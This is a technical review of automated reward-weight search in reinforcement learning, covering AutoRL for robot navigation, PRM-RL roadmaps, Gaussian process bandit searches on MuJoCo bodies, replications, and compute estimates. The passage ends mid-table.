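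CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the best agent's lead doesn't matter. It also needs no gradient, which suits a setting where each training run produces only a success rate. But the ranking can be wrong. Each candidate reward is tested with only one agent, and that agent can do badly because of an unlucky start rather than a bad reward.

Chiang and colleagues departed from the defaults mainly in batch size, training 100 agents at a time. The 1,000 trials therefore took only about ten rounds, which left few chances to use earlier results to choose new trials. Batches of nine would have allowed 111 rounds, but at 12 hours per round the search would have taken eight weeks. Hansen notes that small batches usually converge faster and large ones are better at avoiding local optima, so the large batch had some benefit besides shortening the search.

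CMA-ES ran inside Vizier, Google's internal service for tuning anything with adjustable numbers and a measurable result. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes how a worker process requests a set of values from the service, tests them, returns the score and requests another set. This process works whatever the values are for, and Golovin and colleagues also used it to improve a chocolate chip cookie recipe, with ratings from Google's cafés as the score. By the time of *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024), Vizier had tuned more than 70 million objectives across Google.

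Vizier normally uses a statistical model of past results for searches with fewer than 1,000 trials, and the later AutoRL experiments on simulated bodies used one. Chiang and colleagues don't explain why they chose CMA-ES instead.

Vizier can also stop unpromising trials early. In Golovin and colleagues' tests on neural networks, one such rule gave comparable results with about half the processor time. Chiang and colleagues gave all their agents the full 5 million steps. Early stopping might have worked less well here, because their learning algorithm often forgets what it has learned, so an agent's score halfway through may be a poor predictor of its final score.

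### Searching for a network

That algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. It trains two neural networks together, an actor that turns sensor readings into speeds and a critic that estimates the return from choosing those speeds. Somebody has to choose the width of each layer in both networks.

In its first phase, AutoRL trains agents that have the same networks but different rewards. In the second, it gives every agent the winning reward and varies the network widths. Chiang and colleagues split the search because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings.

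A drawback of this split is that an optimal reward is specific to one agent, and the second phase changes the agent. A different reward might have suited the final networks better, but AutoRL doesn't repeat the reward search after the second phase.

AutoRL also scores agents by the objective in the first phase and by the total reward they collect in the second. The totals are comparable because all agents in the second phase have the same reward weights, and they carry more information than a record of whether the robot arrived on each trip. The risk is that a network may score higher by collecting more reward in ways that don't help the robot arrive.

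### The weights it found

Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, used AutoRL again for the same kind of robot, with a goal radius of 0.25 metres. They list the range that they allowed for each weight and the value that the search chose:

| Term | Allowed range | Chosen weight |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0 to 100 | 62.0 |
| Distance to goal | 0 to 1 | 0.38 |
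| Collision | −100 to 0 | −57.9 |
| Clearance | 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Step | −1 to 0 | −0.43 |
| Turning | 0 to 1 | 0.415 |

People set the range of each weight in advance, which fixed its sign, so the search could not try rewarding collisions or penalizing arrival. The ranges also allowed the two one-off events, arrival and collision, to count up to a hundred times as much as a single step.

The chosen weights look odd because an agent that can't find the goal collects more reward by driving straight into a wall. On each step, a robot that is 10 metres from its goal and 1 metre from the nearest wall loses 3.8 for distance and 0.43 for time, and gains 0.67 for clearance, a net loss of 3.56. If it stands still for 17 steps, or less than four seconds, it loses more than the 57.9 for a collision, which would have ended the attempt.

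An agent that can find the goal has no such incentive. If it drives the 10 metres at full speed, the trip takes 50 steps. It loses about 95 for distance and 21.5 for time, and gains about 33.5 for clearance and 62 for arriving. Ignoring discounting, the total is −21, well above −57.9. These weights therefore work only if agents learn to reach goals before they learn to crash. A designer could hardly tell from the numbers which would happen first, but the search tested the weights by training an agent with them and measuring how often it arrived.

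### Five days, twelve days and 32 years

Chiang and colleagues report that each agent took about 12 hours to train, and that the complete search took several days. They also mention 12 days of simulation time for each agent, and 32 years for all of them. Faust and Francis (2019), in *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, describe the search as 5 billion samples, "equivalent to 32 years of training". These figures are consistent, but they measure different things:

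| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time of one agent | 5 million actions ÷ 5 per second | 11.6 days |
| Driving time of all agents | 1,000 × 11.6 days | 31.7 years |
| Machine time | 1,000 × 12 hours | 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years |
| Waiting time | 10 rounds × 12 hours | 5 days |

The 32 years is the time one real robot would need to take 5 billion actions at five per second, not the time the computers ran. The simulator ran about 23 times as fast as a real robot, including the time spent updating the networks. Francis and colleagues say their simulator is fast because it calculates positions directly from speeds instead of simulating forces.

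The five days may cover only one phase of the search. Faust and Francis write that the second phase repeats the first phase's process. If it also trained 1,000 agents, the whole search took ten days, 24,000 hours of machine time and 10 billion steps. If the 1,000 trials include both phases, the figures in the table are the total. "Several days" fits five better than ten, but neither account is clear on this. Path following needed its own search, which doubles the project's total. The machine time is a minimum, because training one agent may have used more than one process.

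Chiang and colleagues admit that the method is "not sample efficient", but argue that the better driving justifies the extra training. The search happens once, and the agent can then work in buildings it wasn't trained in.

### Success in unseen buildings

All training took place on one floor plan, 23 metres by 18, with no moving obstacles. In the 2018 version, the point-to-point agent from the search scored 0.90 on the objective in training, compared with 0.54 for an agent that Chiang and colleagues had tuned by hand. For path following, the agent from the search scored 0.56 and the hand-tuned one scored 0.26.

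They then tested the agents in simulated copies of three real office buildings, with 7 to 30 times the floor area of the training plan. Point-to-point trips were 5 to 10 metres long. For path following, the start and the goal were at least 35 metres apart. These are the success rates from the journal version:

| Task | AutoRL | Hand-tuned agent | Planner that doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 89% | 86.5% | About 71% |
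| Following a path | 98.7% | 88.3% | 80% |

The abstract of that version says the agents are 26% and 23% more successful than "comparison methods". These percentages are relative to the last column, so the 23% comes from dividing 98.7 by 80, which gives 1.23. The 71% is calculated backwards from the 26%. Planners of this kind follow fixed rules. One of them, the artificial potential field, treats the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it, so the robot can get stuck where the two forces balance.

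The hand-tuned agent is the more relevant comparison for a study of reward search, because it uses the same learning algorithm. Compared with that agent, the gain in reaching a point is only 2.5 percentage points. The gain in path following is much larger, with the failure rate falling from 11.7% to 1.3%.

In the 2018 version, the agent from the search was up to 56% more successful than the hand-tuned one on the point-to-point task, and it did better in all three buildings. The hand-tuned agent had learned to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, and it often hit things that its scanner couldn't see. In the journal version, the hand-tuned agent resembles one from the group's earlier navigation work and nearly matches AutoRL, with an average gap of 2.5 points. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 results unless the hand-tuned agent or the test changed. The apparent benefit of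 automatic search therefore depends heavily on how well somebody has tuned the agent it is compared with.

Both AutoRL agents handled conditions absent from their training. When Chiang and colleagues added up to 40 simulated pedestrians to one of the buildings, the path-following agent's success rate fell slightly and the point-to-point agent's did not fall. Both agents still worked when the typical error in the distance readings was a metre, more than three times the robot's radius. The point-to-point agent failed mainly on longer trips, where it had to get around large fixed obstacles such as the walls between rooms.

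### On a real robot

Chiang and colleagues then ran both agents, without further tuning, on a Fetch, a wheeled research robot about as wide as the simulated one. The Fetch followed an 80-metre path three times and made a 13-metre point-to-point trip three times, always arriving without a collision. It turned more than the simulated robot had, perhaps because of the delay between sensing and moving. It also drove four times along a corridor 0.3 metres wider than itself, and avoided a person playing with a dog.

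The tests covered about 500 metres. The only failures involved things below the height of the laser scanner, such as human feet and the dog's tail. The results are good evidence that the agents work outside the simulator, but not that the reward search was responsible, since the hand-tuned agent didn't drive the real robot.

### How much of the gain came from the reward

The agents in the comparison differ in network size as well as reward, because AutoRL also searched for the sizes of its final agents' networks. In the second AutoRL search, by Francis and colleagues, the three layers of the actor had 241, 12 and 20 units, a combination few people would think to try. Chiang and colleagues do not report how the best agent from the first phase performed in the unseen buildings, which would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the network.

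In the training curves for path following, the best agent after the reward phase still showed catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of a learned skill, while the best agent after the network phase did not. The more stable learning therefore seems to come from the network, or from having another large batch of agents to choose from.

Picking the best of many runs can produce a gain by itself. DDPG is unstable, so two runs with identical settings can end very differently, and the best of 1,000 would probably be good even if they all used the same reward. A fair control would train 1,000 agents under the hand-written reward, with different networks and random starts, and keep the best. Neither version of the paper includes this control. Faust and colleagues later made a more controlled comparison on simulated bodies.

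The large gain in path following is even harder to attribute to one cause, because the search also set the waypoint spacing, the radius at which a waypoint counts as reached, and the number of past readings the agent receives. The radius is also part of the objective, so a search can raise its score by choosing a larger radius, which makes every waypoint easier to reach. The training scores of 0.56 and 0.26 are comparable only if both agents were scored with the same radius, and Chiang and colleagues don't say whether they were.

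Francis and colleagues varied only the reward. To train a simulated car, which can't turn on the spot, they kept the network sizes fixed and searched over five reward weights. The car learned to make three-point turns and, guided by a map, completed about 86% of its trips. This shows that a reward search can produce a capable driver without a network search, but they had no hand-tuned car for comparison.

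After an analysis of which reward terms had helped the first robot most, Francis and colleagues dropped the terms for clearance, turning and distance from the car's reward, and added terms for progress towards the goal and for reversing. The first robot's weights did not carry over to the car. The car's search produced weights of 0.82 for arrival and −1.80 for a collision, compared with 62 and −57.9 for the first robot.

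### Long trips with PRM-RL

An agent that can drive 10 metres is of little use by itself in an office block. *PRM-RL* (2017) introduced a way to combine such an agent, trained by reinforcement learning (RL), with a probabilistic roadmap (PRM), a standard planning method that scatters points over a floor plan and connects pairs of them to form a network of routes. An ordinary roadmap connects two points if a straight line between them is clear, but PRM-RL connects them only if the trained agent can reliably drive from one to the other.

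In the version by Francis and colleagues, which uses an AutoRL agent, it works as follows:

1. The program scatters points at random over the building's map.
2. For each pair of points within 10 metres of each other, it simulates the agent driving between them 20 times.
3. It connects the pair if the agent succeeds in at least 90% of the attempts, or in all of them under a stricter setting.
4. For a given trip, it finds the shortest route through the connected points.
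5. The robot drives to each point on the route in turn, using the same agent.

The roadmap thus includes routes round corners, where there is no straight line, and leaves out gaps that look wide enough but where the agent tends to crash. Francis and colleagues tested it in the three office buildings on trips of up to 100 metres:

| Method | Trips completed |
|---|---|
| AutoRL agent without a roadmap | 8.5% |
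| Straight-line roadmap with a planner that doesn't learn | 40.5% |
| PRM-RL with the earlier hand-tuned agent | 49% |
| PRM-RL with an AutoRL agent | 86.5% |
| The same, with more points and the stricter setting | 91.7% |

Errors multiply along a route, which can explain why success rose from 49% to 86.5% on long trips when the gap on short trips was only 2.5 points. If a trip has ten stages, a robot that succeeds at about 98.6% of stages completes 86.5% of its trips, while one that succeeds at about 93% completes only 49%. A modest improvement in short-range driving can therefore produce a much larger improvement in a system that uses the agent as one part. However, the 49% comes from the earlier paper's own tests, so some of the difference may be due to other changes.

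Real robots drove more than 5.8 kilometres with this method, at three sites, and completed about 86% of their trips. The longest successful trip was 221 metres. At one site the robot completed three of eight trips with the looser roadmap setting, and 11 of 13 with the denser, stricter one. The program doesn't update the roadmap after building it, so a new wall can make a route useless. The robot also doesn't plan a new route if it has to swerve off course.

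Building a roadmap can take more computing than the reward search. The largest roadmap covered a complex of four connected buildings, 288 metres by 163. Building it took 300 workers four days, or 28,800 worker-hours, more than twice the minimum for a search of 1,000 trials. The simulated robot completed 82% of trips of up to 100 metres on that map, and 57% of trips of up to a kilometre.

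## Reward search against ordinary tuning on simulated bodies

The navigation experiments compared the best of 1,000 agents with a hand-tuned one, so some of the improvement could have come from having more attempts. In 2019, Faust and colleagues used simulated bodies to compare a search over reward weights with a search over learning settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor. This comparison was fairer because both searches kept the best of many runs.

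### Four tasks and three ways of tuning

The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers widely use to test reinforcement learning.

| Task | Body | Controls | Task objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Four legs | 8 | Distance travelled |
| Walker | Two legs, moving in a flat plane | 6 | Distance travelled |
| Humanoid Standup | Human-like, starts lying down | 17 | Height reached |
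| Humanoid | Human-like, starts upright | 17 | Distance travelled |

Faust and colleagues trained agents for each task in three ways:

- with the standard reward and default learning settings, which they call hand-tuned
- with the standard reward and learning settings chosen by Vizier
- with reward weights chosen by Vizier and default learning settings

The standard reward is the sum of up to four terms: achievement (speed, or height in Standup), a penalty for effort, a penalty for hard impacts, and a bonus for staying alive. Walker has no impact term, so the reward search set three weights for Walker and four for the other tasks.

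The experiments used two learning algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from recent experience and so needs more steps. Each SAC agent trained for 2 million steps, and each PPO agent for about 19.8 million, or 158.4 million on the two humanoid tasks. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and scored each finished policy over 50 test runs.

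They also used two kinds of objective, the task objective in the table and the standard return, which is the total reward under the benchmark's usual weights. Training with new weights can raise even the standard return, because the agents are limited.

### How Gaussian process bandits choose the next reward

The reward search used a method called Gaussian process bandits. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with the problem of finding the hottest spot in a building full of temperature sensors, when every reading drains a battery. Nearby spots have similar temperatures, so each reading also gives some information about the area around it. In a reward search, a set of weights corresponds to a spot in the building, the agent's score to the temperature, and a whole training run to one reading.

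A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the finished trials to give every untested set of weights, θ, a predicted score μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). The uncertainty is small near weights the search has already tested and larger far from them. The rule for choosing the next trial is:

next θ = arg max [ μ(θ) + κ σ(θ) ]

The number κ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain candidates. Suppose κ is 1.8 and reward A has a predicted distance of 40 metres with an uncertainty of 5, so its score is 40 + 1.8 × 5 = 49. Reward B has a prediction of 35 with an uncertainty of 10, so its score is 35 + 1.8 × 10 = 53. The search tests B, although A has the higher prediction. If B's agent then covers only 20 metres, the model lowers its predictions for B and similar rewards, and the search moves on to different ones. Srinivas and colleagues explain that a search which always takes the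 highest prediction tends to get stuck on a local peak, while one that always takes the most uncertain candidate wastes trials on regions that can't contain the best.

They also proved that if the score varies smoothly enough with θ, the average gap between the tested candidates and the best one shrinks towards zero as the trials continue. This guarantee concerns the long run, so it gives little idea of how well the search will do in 1,000 trials.

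Faust and colleagues cite this method but don't give the exact rule their search used. According to Golovin and colleagues, Vizier's default in 2017 was a closely related method called expected improvement. It picks the candidate with the largest average gain over the best score so far, counting the gain as zero whenever the candidate falls short of that score.

With 100 workers, the search must also choose new weights while many runs are unfinished. The 2024 version of Vizier, described in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*, calculates uncertainty as if the unfinished runs were complete. This makes it less likely to have several workers test nearly the same reward function.

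This version of AutoRL is only loosely "evolutionary", the term Faust and colleagues use for it. The search has a population of agents and keeps the best, but it doesn't create new candidates by mutating or combining earlier ones, and the statistical model learns from bad trials as well as good ones. CMA-ES, which chose the weights for the navigation robots, is a true evolutionary method. The 2024 version of Vizier contains an evolutionary routine, but it only searches the statistical model for the most promising candidate, without training any agents.

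### A large gain on one task

Reward search outperformed tuned learning settings in 12 of the 16 combinations of task, algorithm and objective. It did better on all four tasks under both objectives with SAC, and on Walker and Humanoid with PPO, but had no advantage on Ant or Standup with PPO. The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks. On Humanoid, with distance as the objective, the gain was 489% with SAC and, it appears, 64% with PPO (the paper doesn't name the algorithm for the second figure).

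The reward searches also produced more high-scoring trials than the searches over learning settings. This is better evidence than the winner's score, because one lucky run can't produce it. However, the reward search was easier because it had at most four numbers to choose, while the paper lists seven learning settings for SAC and eleven for PPO. A badly chosen learning rate can also ruin a run, and badly chosen reward weights probably do so less often if they all have sensible signs.

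With some of the winning rewards, agents peaked only late in training. This happened with SAC on Ant and Standup, and with PPO on Humanoid. Faust and colleagues suspect that the other agents had got stuck in a local optimum. A search that stopped unpromising runs early might have discarded these rewards.

These are the weights that the four Humanoid searches chose:

| Term | SAC, distance | SAC, standard return | PPO, distance | PPO, standard return |
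|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Effort | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Impact | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Survival | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The survival bonus has the smallest weight in every column, probably because a large bonus would reward standing still, which is safer than running. The other weights vary a lot. With distance as the objective, achievement has nearly three times the weight of impact for SAC, but less than a quarter of it for PPO. So even with only these four terms, no single reward is best for Humanoid.

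### Standing up, and falling down again

In Standup, the obvious pass-or-fail objective is whether the humanoid reaches a standing height of about 1.4 metres. Faust and colleagues found that this gave the search too little information, because few agents ever got that high. Many levelled off at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or rise onto one knee. A pass-or-fail objective gives all of these agents a score of zero, so the search can't use it to identify which rewards bring the humanoid closer to standing.

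The same kind of objective had worked for the navigation robots because some of their goals were nearby and easy to reach. Even a robot that navigated poorly sometimes reached one, so its success rate was informative. For Standup, Faust and colleagues instead scored agents by height, which gives credit for partial progress without anyone having to choose weights.

With height as the objective, no agent stood up fully, and the best SAC agents from both searches settled into a steady crouch. With the standard return as the objective, reward search with SAC produced the only agent that stood up fully, but it then kept falling over and standing up again. The humanoid is supposed to stand up and stay standing, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* documentation.

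The standard reward gives credit for height at every step, which may explain the loop. A humanoid that spends 60% of its time at 1.4 metres and the rest at 0.3 metres has an average height of 0.96 metres, which is higher than one that crouches steadily at 0.75 metres. The search optimised the objective it was given, but that objective didn't fully describe what the designer wanted. Agents trained for the two objectives otherwise performed similarly, and on Humanoid the ones selected for distance went the farthest. Faust and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that a simple objective can replace a carefully weighted one.

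### What the winner's score leaves open

Faust and colleagues don't report retraining agents under the winning rewards with new random seeds. The 50 test runs show how reliably one trained policy performs, but not whether training again with the same reward would produce another good policy.

Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for learning settings in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*. They warn that the setting that looks best during a search can perform worse later, because some settings give much more variable results than others. To measure this variability, they trained agents under 512 combinations of settings for each task, 50 times per combination.

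The paper's search method gives each candidate two runs, then adds more, up to 20, while the candidate might still turn out to be the best. It penalises candidates whose results vary widely, and it generally outperformed a standard Gaussian process search on a score that combines average performance with consistency. The experiments didn't include reward weights, but the method should suit a reward search because it uses the extra runs only on promising candidates.

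The 489% gain means that the best agent from the reward search went almost six times as far as the best agent with tuned learning settings. That could be 59 metres instead of 10, or 589 instead of 100. In the first case, the result would mostly show that the comparison agent could barely walk. Faust and colleagues plot the distances but don't state them in the text. Their tests produced only one very large gain of this kind, so it is a poor guide to what reward search usually adds.

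The search also relied on reward terms that the benchmark's designers had already devised. The study therefore shows that standard weights can be far from the best for a particular learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that a search could design a reward for a new task. Faust and colleagues presented the study at a workshop and called for a deeper analysis.

### Tuning the reward and the learning settings together

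One obvious arm was missing, a search over reward weights and learning settings together. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, added it, and their study is also the closest thing to a replication. They tuned the reward weights, the learning settings or both, for PPO and SAC, on versions of Ant and Humanoid in a different simulator called Brax. They ran each search five times and retrained each winner with ten new random seeds. These are the median scores for distance travelled:

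| Task and algorithm | Reward weights only | Learning settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Ant, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |

Reward search again did better than tuned learning settings for SAC on Humanoid, but by 8% instead of 489%. For PPO on Humanoid, tuned learning settings did better. Dierkes and colleagues also tested a simulated lunar lander with both algorithms and a table-wiping robot arm with SAC. Tuning only the reward did better in two of the seven comparisons, both with SAC. They conclude that neither kind of tuning is consistently better.

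Differences between the two studies could explain some of this. Dierkes and colleagues started from stronger default settings for SAC, which came from an earlier tuning effort. Their searches were also much smaller, equivalent to 133 full-length trials for PPO and 80 for SAC. They gave candidates short training runs first and continued only the promising ones, which could have eliminated rewards that work slowly. Still, their results are the better guide to what a designer can expect, because they come from retrained agents.

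The results of Dierkes and colleagues do support one detail from the earlier study, which suggested that the humanoid learns to travel farther when it gets relatively less reward for staying upright. In the standard Brax reward for Humanoid, the weight on distance is a quarter of the weight on staying upright. In the best combinations that Dierkes and colleagues found, the weight on distance was 3.3 times the weight on staying upright for PPO and 2.5 times for SAC.

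Tuning the reward and the learning settings together gave the best result on Humanoid, 13% to 14% above the better of the two separate searches. On Ant, it roughly matched tuning the learning settings alone. In the SAC experiments, the combined search usually caught up with the best separate search after about a third of its budget, even though it had more numbers to choose.

The method for choosing the weights made less difference. In one version, the program tuned the learning settings as usual but drew new reward weights at random for each trial. With SAC on Humanoid, this version scored 5,913, 2% below the full method. With PPO the difference was larger: this version scored 5,112 and the full method 5,433.

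Dierkes and colleagues studied why learning settings and reward weights interact by training PPO on the lunar lander. They crossed 100 values of one learning setting with 100 values of one reward weight and trained ten times per combination. The best weight for approaching the landing pad changed sharply with the learning settings. The weight for tilting hardly mattered, and its best value was usually near zero. A designer who fixes either the learning settings or the reward weights first may therefore choose the wrong values for the other.

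SAC adds a further complication because it also gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. If every reward weight doubles, that bonus counts for half as much relative to the reward, so the agent explores less. Some versions of SAC correct for this automatically. In the others, searching over reward weights partly amounts to tuning a learning setting. Dierkes and colleagues dealt with this by tuning the overall size of the reward separately from the balance between its terms, which significantly improved the results on Ant.

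The table-wiping task has a flaw similar to Standup's. An agent can get more of the standard reward by keeping the sponge on a partly dirty table until time runs out than by cleaning the table quickly. Combined tuning produced agents that wiped up more dirt but scored lower on the standard reward than agents for which only the learning settings were tuned.

### Reward tuning in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work still tunes the reward with the learning settings fixed. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) had a language model write complete reward functions and gave each one a full training run under the benchmark's published settings. On ten two-handed manipulation tasks, agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time, while agents trained with the best rewards found in 128 trials per task succeeded 91.8% of the time. The results don't show how many rejected rewards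 would have worked with different learning settings.

Designers of new systems, who have no published settings to start from, face both problems at once. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes a spacecraft docking project in which the reward and learning settings were adjusted by hand after each complete training run. Small changes to the problem meant tuning again. The automatic alternative, Bayesian optimisation (the family of methods that includes Gaussian process bandits), also needed a full training run for every combination it tested.

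In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent adjusted the reward weights of a simulated four-legged robot over successive waves of experiments. The error in the robot's speed fell from 0.38 in the third wave to 0.263 in the twelfth. Larger weights on following the commanded speed raised the total reward but made the robot follow it less accurately, so a search that ranked candidates by total reward would have favored the less accurate ones.

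*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) avoids fixing the reward weights in advance. Its method reduces the weight on the main reward relative to the penalties as a walking robot approaches a safety limit, such as a maximum tilt. The designer must instead choose the limits, which, unlike reward weights, have a physical meaning.

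## Trials, simulated steps and machine time compared

The computing that a reward search uses is the product of four numbers:

total = candidates × runs per candidate × steps per run × computing per step

A run is the training of one agent or, in the gridworlds, one life. The navigation search by Chiang and colleagues used 12,000 worker-hours for 1,000 runs of 5 million steps each, or about 8.6 milliseconds of a worker's time per step for simulation and learning together. The same worker-hours could have trained ten agents under each of 100 rewards, which would have given more reliable scores for fewer rewards.

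### Every search in one table

Ordinary type marks figures that researchers reported, italics mark figures calculated from them, and a question mark marks unknown figures. A dash marks methods that change the reward during a run and so have no separate candidates. The Boxes totals are for one setting of the learning rate and the rate of random actions.

| Search | Candidates | Runs per candidate | Steps per run | Total steps | Machine time |
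|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry-Thirsty, 2009 list | 3,240 | ? | 75,000 | *at least 243 million* | ? |
| Hungry-Thirsty, 2023 list | 5,196 | 10 | *400,000* | *20.8 billion* | ? |
| Boxes, food throughout | 54,000 | 200 | 10,000 | *108 billion* | ? |
| Boxes, food in second half only | 54,000 | 200 | 20,000 | *216 billion* | ? |
| Foraging | ? | 200 | 10,000 | *2 million per candidate* | ? |
| Evolved programs, Hungry-Thirsty | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
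| Curiosity programs, first round | 26,000 | ? | 2,500 | *up to 65 million with one run each* | *320 GPU-hours* |
| Gradient between lives, Hungry-Thirsty | over 100 | 1 | *about 70,000* | *over 7 million* | minutes |
| Gradient between lives, Boxes | 30 | 1 | 10,000 | *300,000* | ? |
| Gradient within one life, foraging | – | – | 5,000 | ? | ? |
| Bonus for an Atari planner, per game | – | – | up to 1 million | *up to 1 million* | *up to 83 hours* |
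| Bonus for a learning Atari agent, per game | – | – | 50 million | ? | ? |
| Rewards learned over many lives | – | – | ? | *250 million to 1 billion* | ? |
| Capture the Flag, 30 agents | – | – | 2 billion | *60 billion* | ? |
| AutoRL, navigation, per task | 1,000 | 1 | 5 million | 5 billion | *12,000 worker-hours* |
| AutoRL, any simulated body, SAC | up to 1,000 | 1 | 2 million | *up to 2 billion* | ? |
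| AutoRL, Ant or Walker, PPO | up to 1,000 | 1 | 19.8 million | *up to 19.8 billion* | ? |
| AutoRL, humanoid tasks, PPO | up to 1,000 | 1 | 158.4 million | *up to 158.4 billion* | ? |

The first Boxes total is 54,000 rewards × 200 environments × 10,000 steps, or 108 billion steps. This assumes that every reward was tested in all 200 sampled environments, which fits the averages that Singh and colleagues plot. The two versions of the experiment total 324 billion steps. They repeated this for several learning settings but don't say how many. They also don't give the number of lives per reward for the 2009 Hungry-Thirsty list. The total would be 243 million steps with one life per reward, or 48.6 billion with 200, as in Boxes.

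If each of the 16 AutoRL searches on simulated bodies by Faust and colleagues used its full 1,000 trials, the totals are:

- SAC: 8 searches × 2 billion = 16 billion steps
- PPO on Ant and Walker: 4 searches × 19.8 billion = 79.2 billion steps
- PPO on the humanoid tasks: 4 searches × 158.4 billion = 633.6 billion steps

That is about 730 billion steps, and PPO on the humanoid tasks accounts for 87% of them. Including the comparison searches over learning settings would roughly double the total if they were the same size. But the two versions of Boxes would exceed 730 billion steps with only three learning settings.

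For navigation, the machine time is less certain than the 5 billion steps that Faust and Francis give. Chiang and colleagues write in their discussion that training the 1,000 agents took 12 days, but their other figures imply five. They may have meant the driving time of a single agent. If 100 workers did run for 12 days, the search used 28,800 worker-hours.

Dabney and Barto had the smallest totals. Their gradient method found a good reward for Boxes in 300,000 steps, 1/360,000 of the exhaustive search's total for one learning setting. Their program spent more than half its time on work other than simulating lives, mainly calculating gradients, so the saving in machine time is perhaps half as large.

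A reward search looks less worthwhile in another of Dabney and Barto's tests, a grid with three rooms and one fixed goal. Their method took 25 lives to find a reward. If these were as long as the 70,000-step test lives, the search took 1.75 million steps, about nine times the 200,000 that ordinary Q-learning took to solve the task in one life. The learned reward performed about as well as a shaping reward they built from the Q-learning solution.

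### How much calculation a step needs

The Boxes search used about 22 times as many steps as a navigation search, even counting only one version and one learning setting. But a Q-learning agent in Boxes does little computation per step. It compares six table entries to choose an action, compares six more to find the best next value, and updates one entry with three multiplications and two additions. Including the simulator's work, 50 operations per step is a reasonable guess.

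The published network sizes allow a rough estimate of the arithmetic in each training step for the robots. The final point-to-point agent takes in three sets of 64 distance readings, each with two numbers for the goal, or 198 numbers. Its actor has layers of 50, 20 and 10 units, and its critic is about the same size, so each network has roughly 11,000 weights. Using a weight once takes a multiplication and an addition. To learn from one stored step, DDPG does the equivalent of about four passes through the actor and six through the critic, or about 220,000 operations. If it learns from 64 stored steps after every new one, a common choice, it does about 14 million operations per new step. The path-following agent's networks are larger, and the same calculation gives about 190 million.

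| Search | Steps | Operations per step | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, one version and one setting | 108 billion | 50 | 5 × 10¹² |
| AutoRL, reaching a point | 5 billion | 14 million | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| AutoRL, following a path | 5 billion | 190 million | 10¹⁸ |

By these estimates, the navigation searches did between 13,000 and 180,000 times as much arithmetic as the Boxes search. The robot figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because Chiang and colleagues don't give the number of stored steps per update, and the published network sizes come from AutoRL's second phase, not from the reward search. But the estimates are consistent with the measured 8.6 milliseconds per step. At that speed, they imply between 1.7 billion and 22 billion operations per second, which is plausible for a worker with one or several processor cores.

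The Boxes search and AutoRL probably differ less in machine time than in the amount of arithmetic. At one microsecond per step, a realistic speed for efficient code, 108 billion steps take 30 hours on one worker. To reach 12,000 hours, each step would have to take 0.4 milliseconds. But if Singh and colleagues ran both versions with nine learning settings, each step would only have to take about 15 microseconds, and a program in a slow language could well take that long. The Boxes search therefore probably used much less machine time than AutoRL, but the published figures don't prove it.

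Most of the difference comes from the learning algorithm, as the Hungry-Thirsty task shows. If Booth and colleagues had tested each of their 5,196 rewards with ten neural-network agents, at 3 to 11 minutes per agent, the search would have taken between 2,600 and 9,500 hours. The upper figure is not far below AutoRL's 12,000 hours, even though the Hungry-Thirsty simulator only moves a marker between squares.

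A planning agent can also need a lot of computing on a small grid. In the foraging task, the agent recomputes its whole plan from zero after every step. Only 15 situations can occur, with five actions in each, so the plan has 75 entries. With a discount factor of 0.99, the program recalculates all 75 about 690 times before the changes shrink to a thousandth of their original size. That is about 52,000 calculations per step, while Q-learning changes only one entry. Testing a single foraging reward over 200 lives takes roughly 100 billion such calculations, about as many as the Boxes search made for all 54,000 rewards at one learning setting.

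Faust and colleagues don't give network sizes or machine time for the simulated bodies, but they do say how often PPO updates its networks. It trains 25 times on each batch, which holds 30 episodes for Ant and Walker and 240 for the humanoid tasks. If episodes last the usual 1,000 steps, both step totals come to 660 batches, so agents on the humanoid tasks get the same number of updates as the others, with eight times as much experience per update.

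PPO thus learns from each step about 25 times. SAC usually makes one update per step, and the paper's settings suggest that each update uses 256 stored steps. An SAC agent would then process 512 million examples (2 million × 256), and a PPO agent on Ant or Walker would process 495 million (19.8 million × 25), so the tenfold gap in steps almost disappears. On the humanoid tasks, PPO simulates nearly eighty times as many steps as SAC but processes only about eight times as many examples. SAC also trains more networks on each example, which would narrow the gap further.

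### What parallel workers change

The number of workers affects how long a search takes and how much later trials can draw on earlier results. The table shows this for 1,000 trials of 12 hours each, run in complete rounds. All four versions use 12,000 worker-hours.

| Workers | Elapsed time | Trials chosen without any results | Average number of finished trials behind a choice | Times the search can use new results |
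|---|---|---|---|---|
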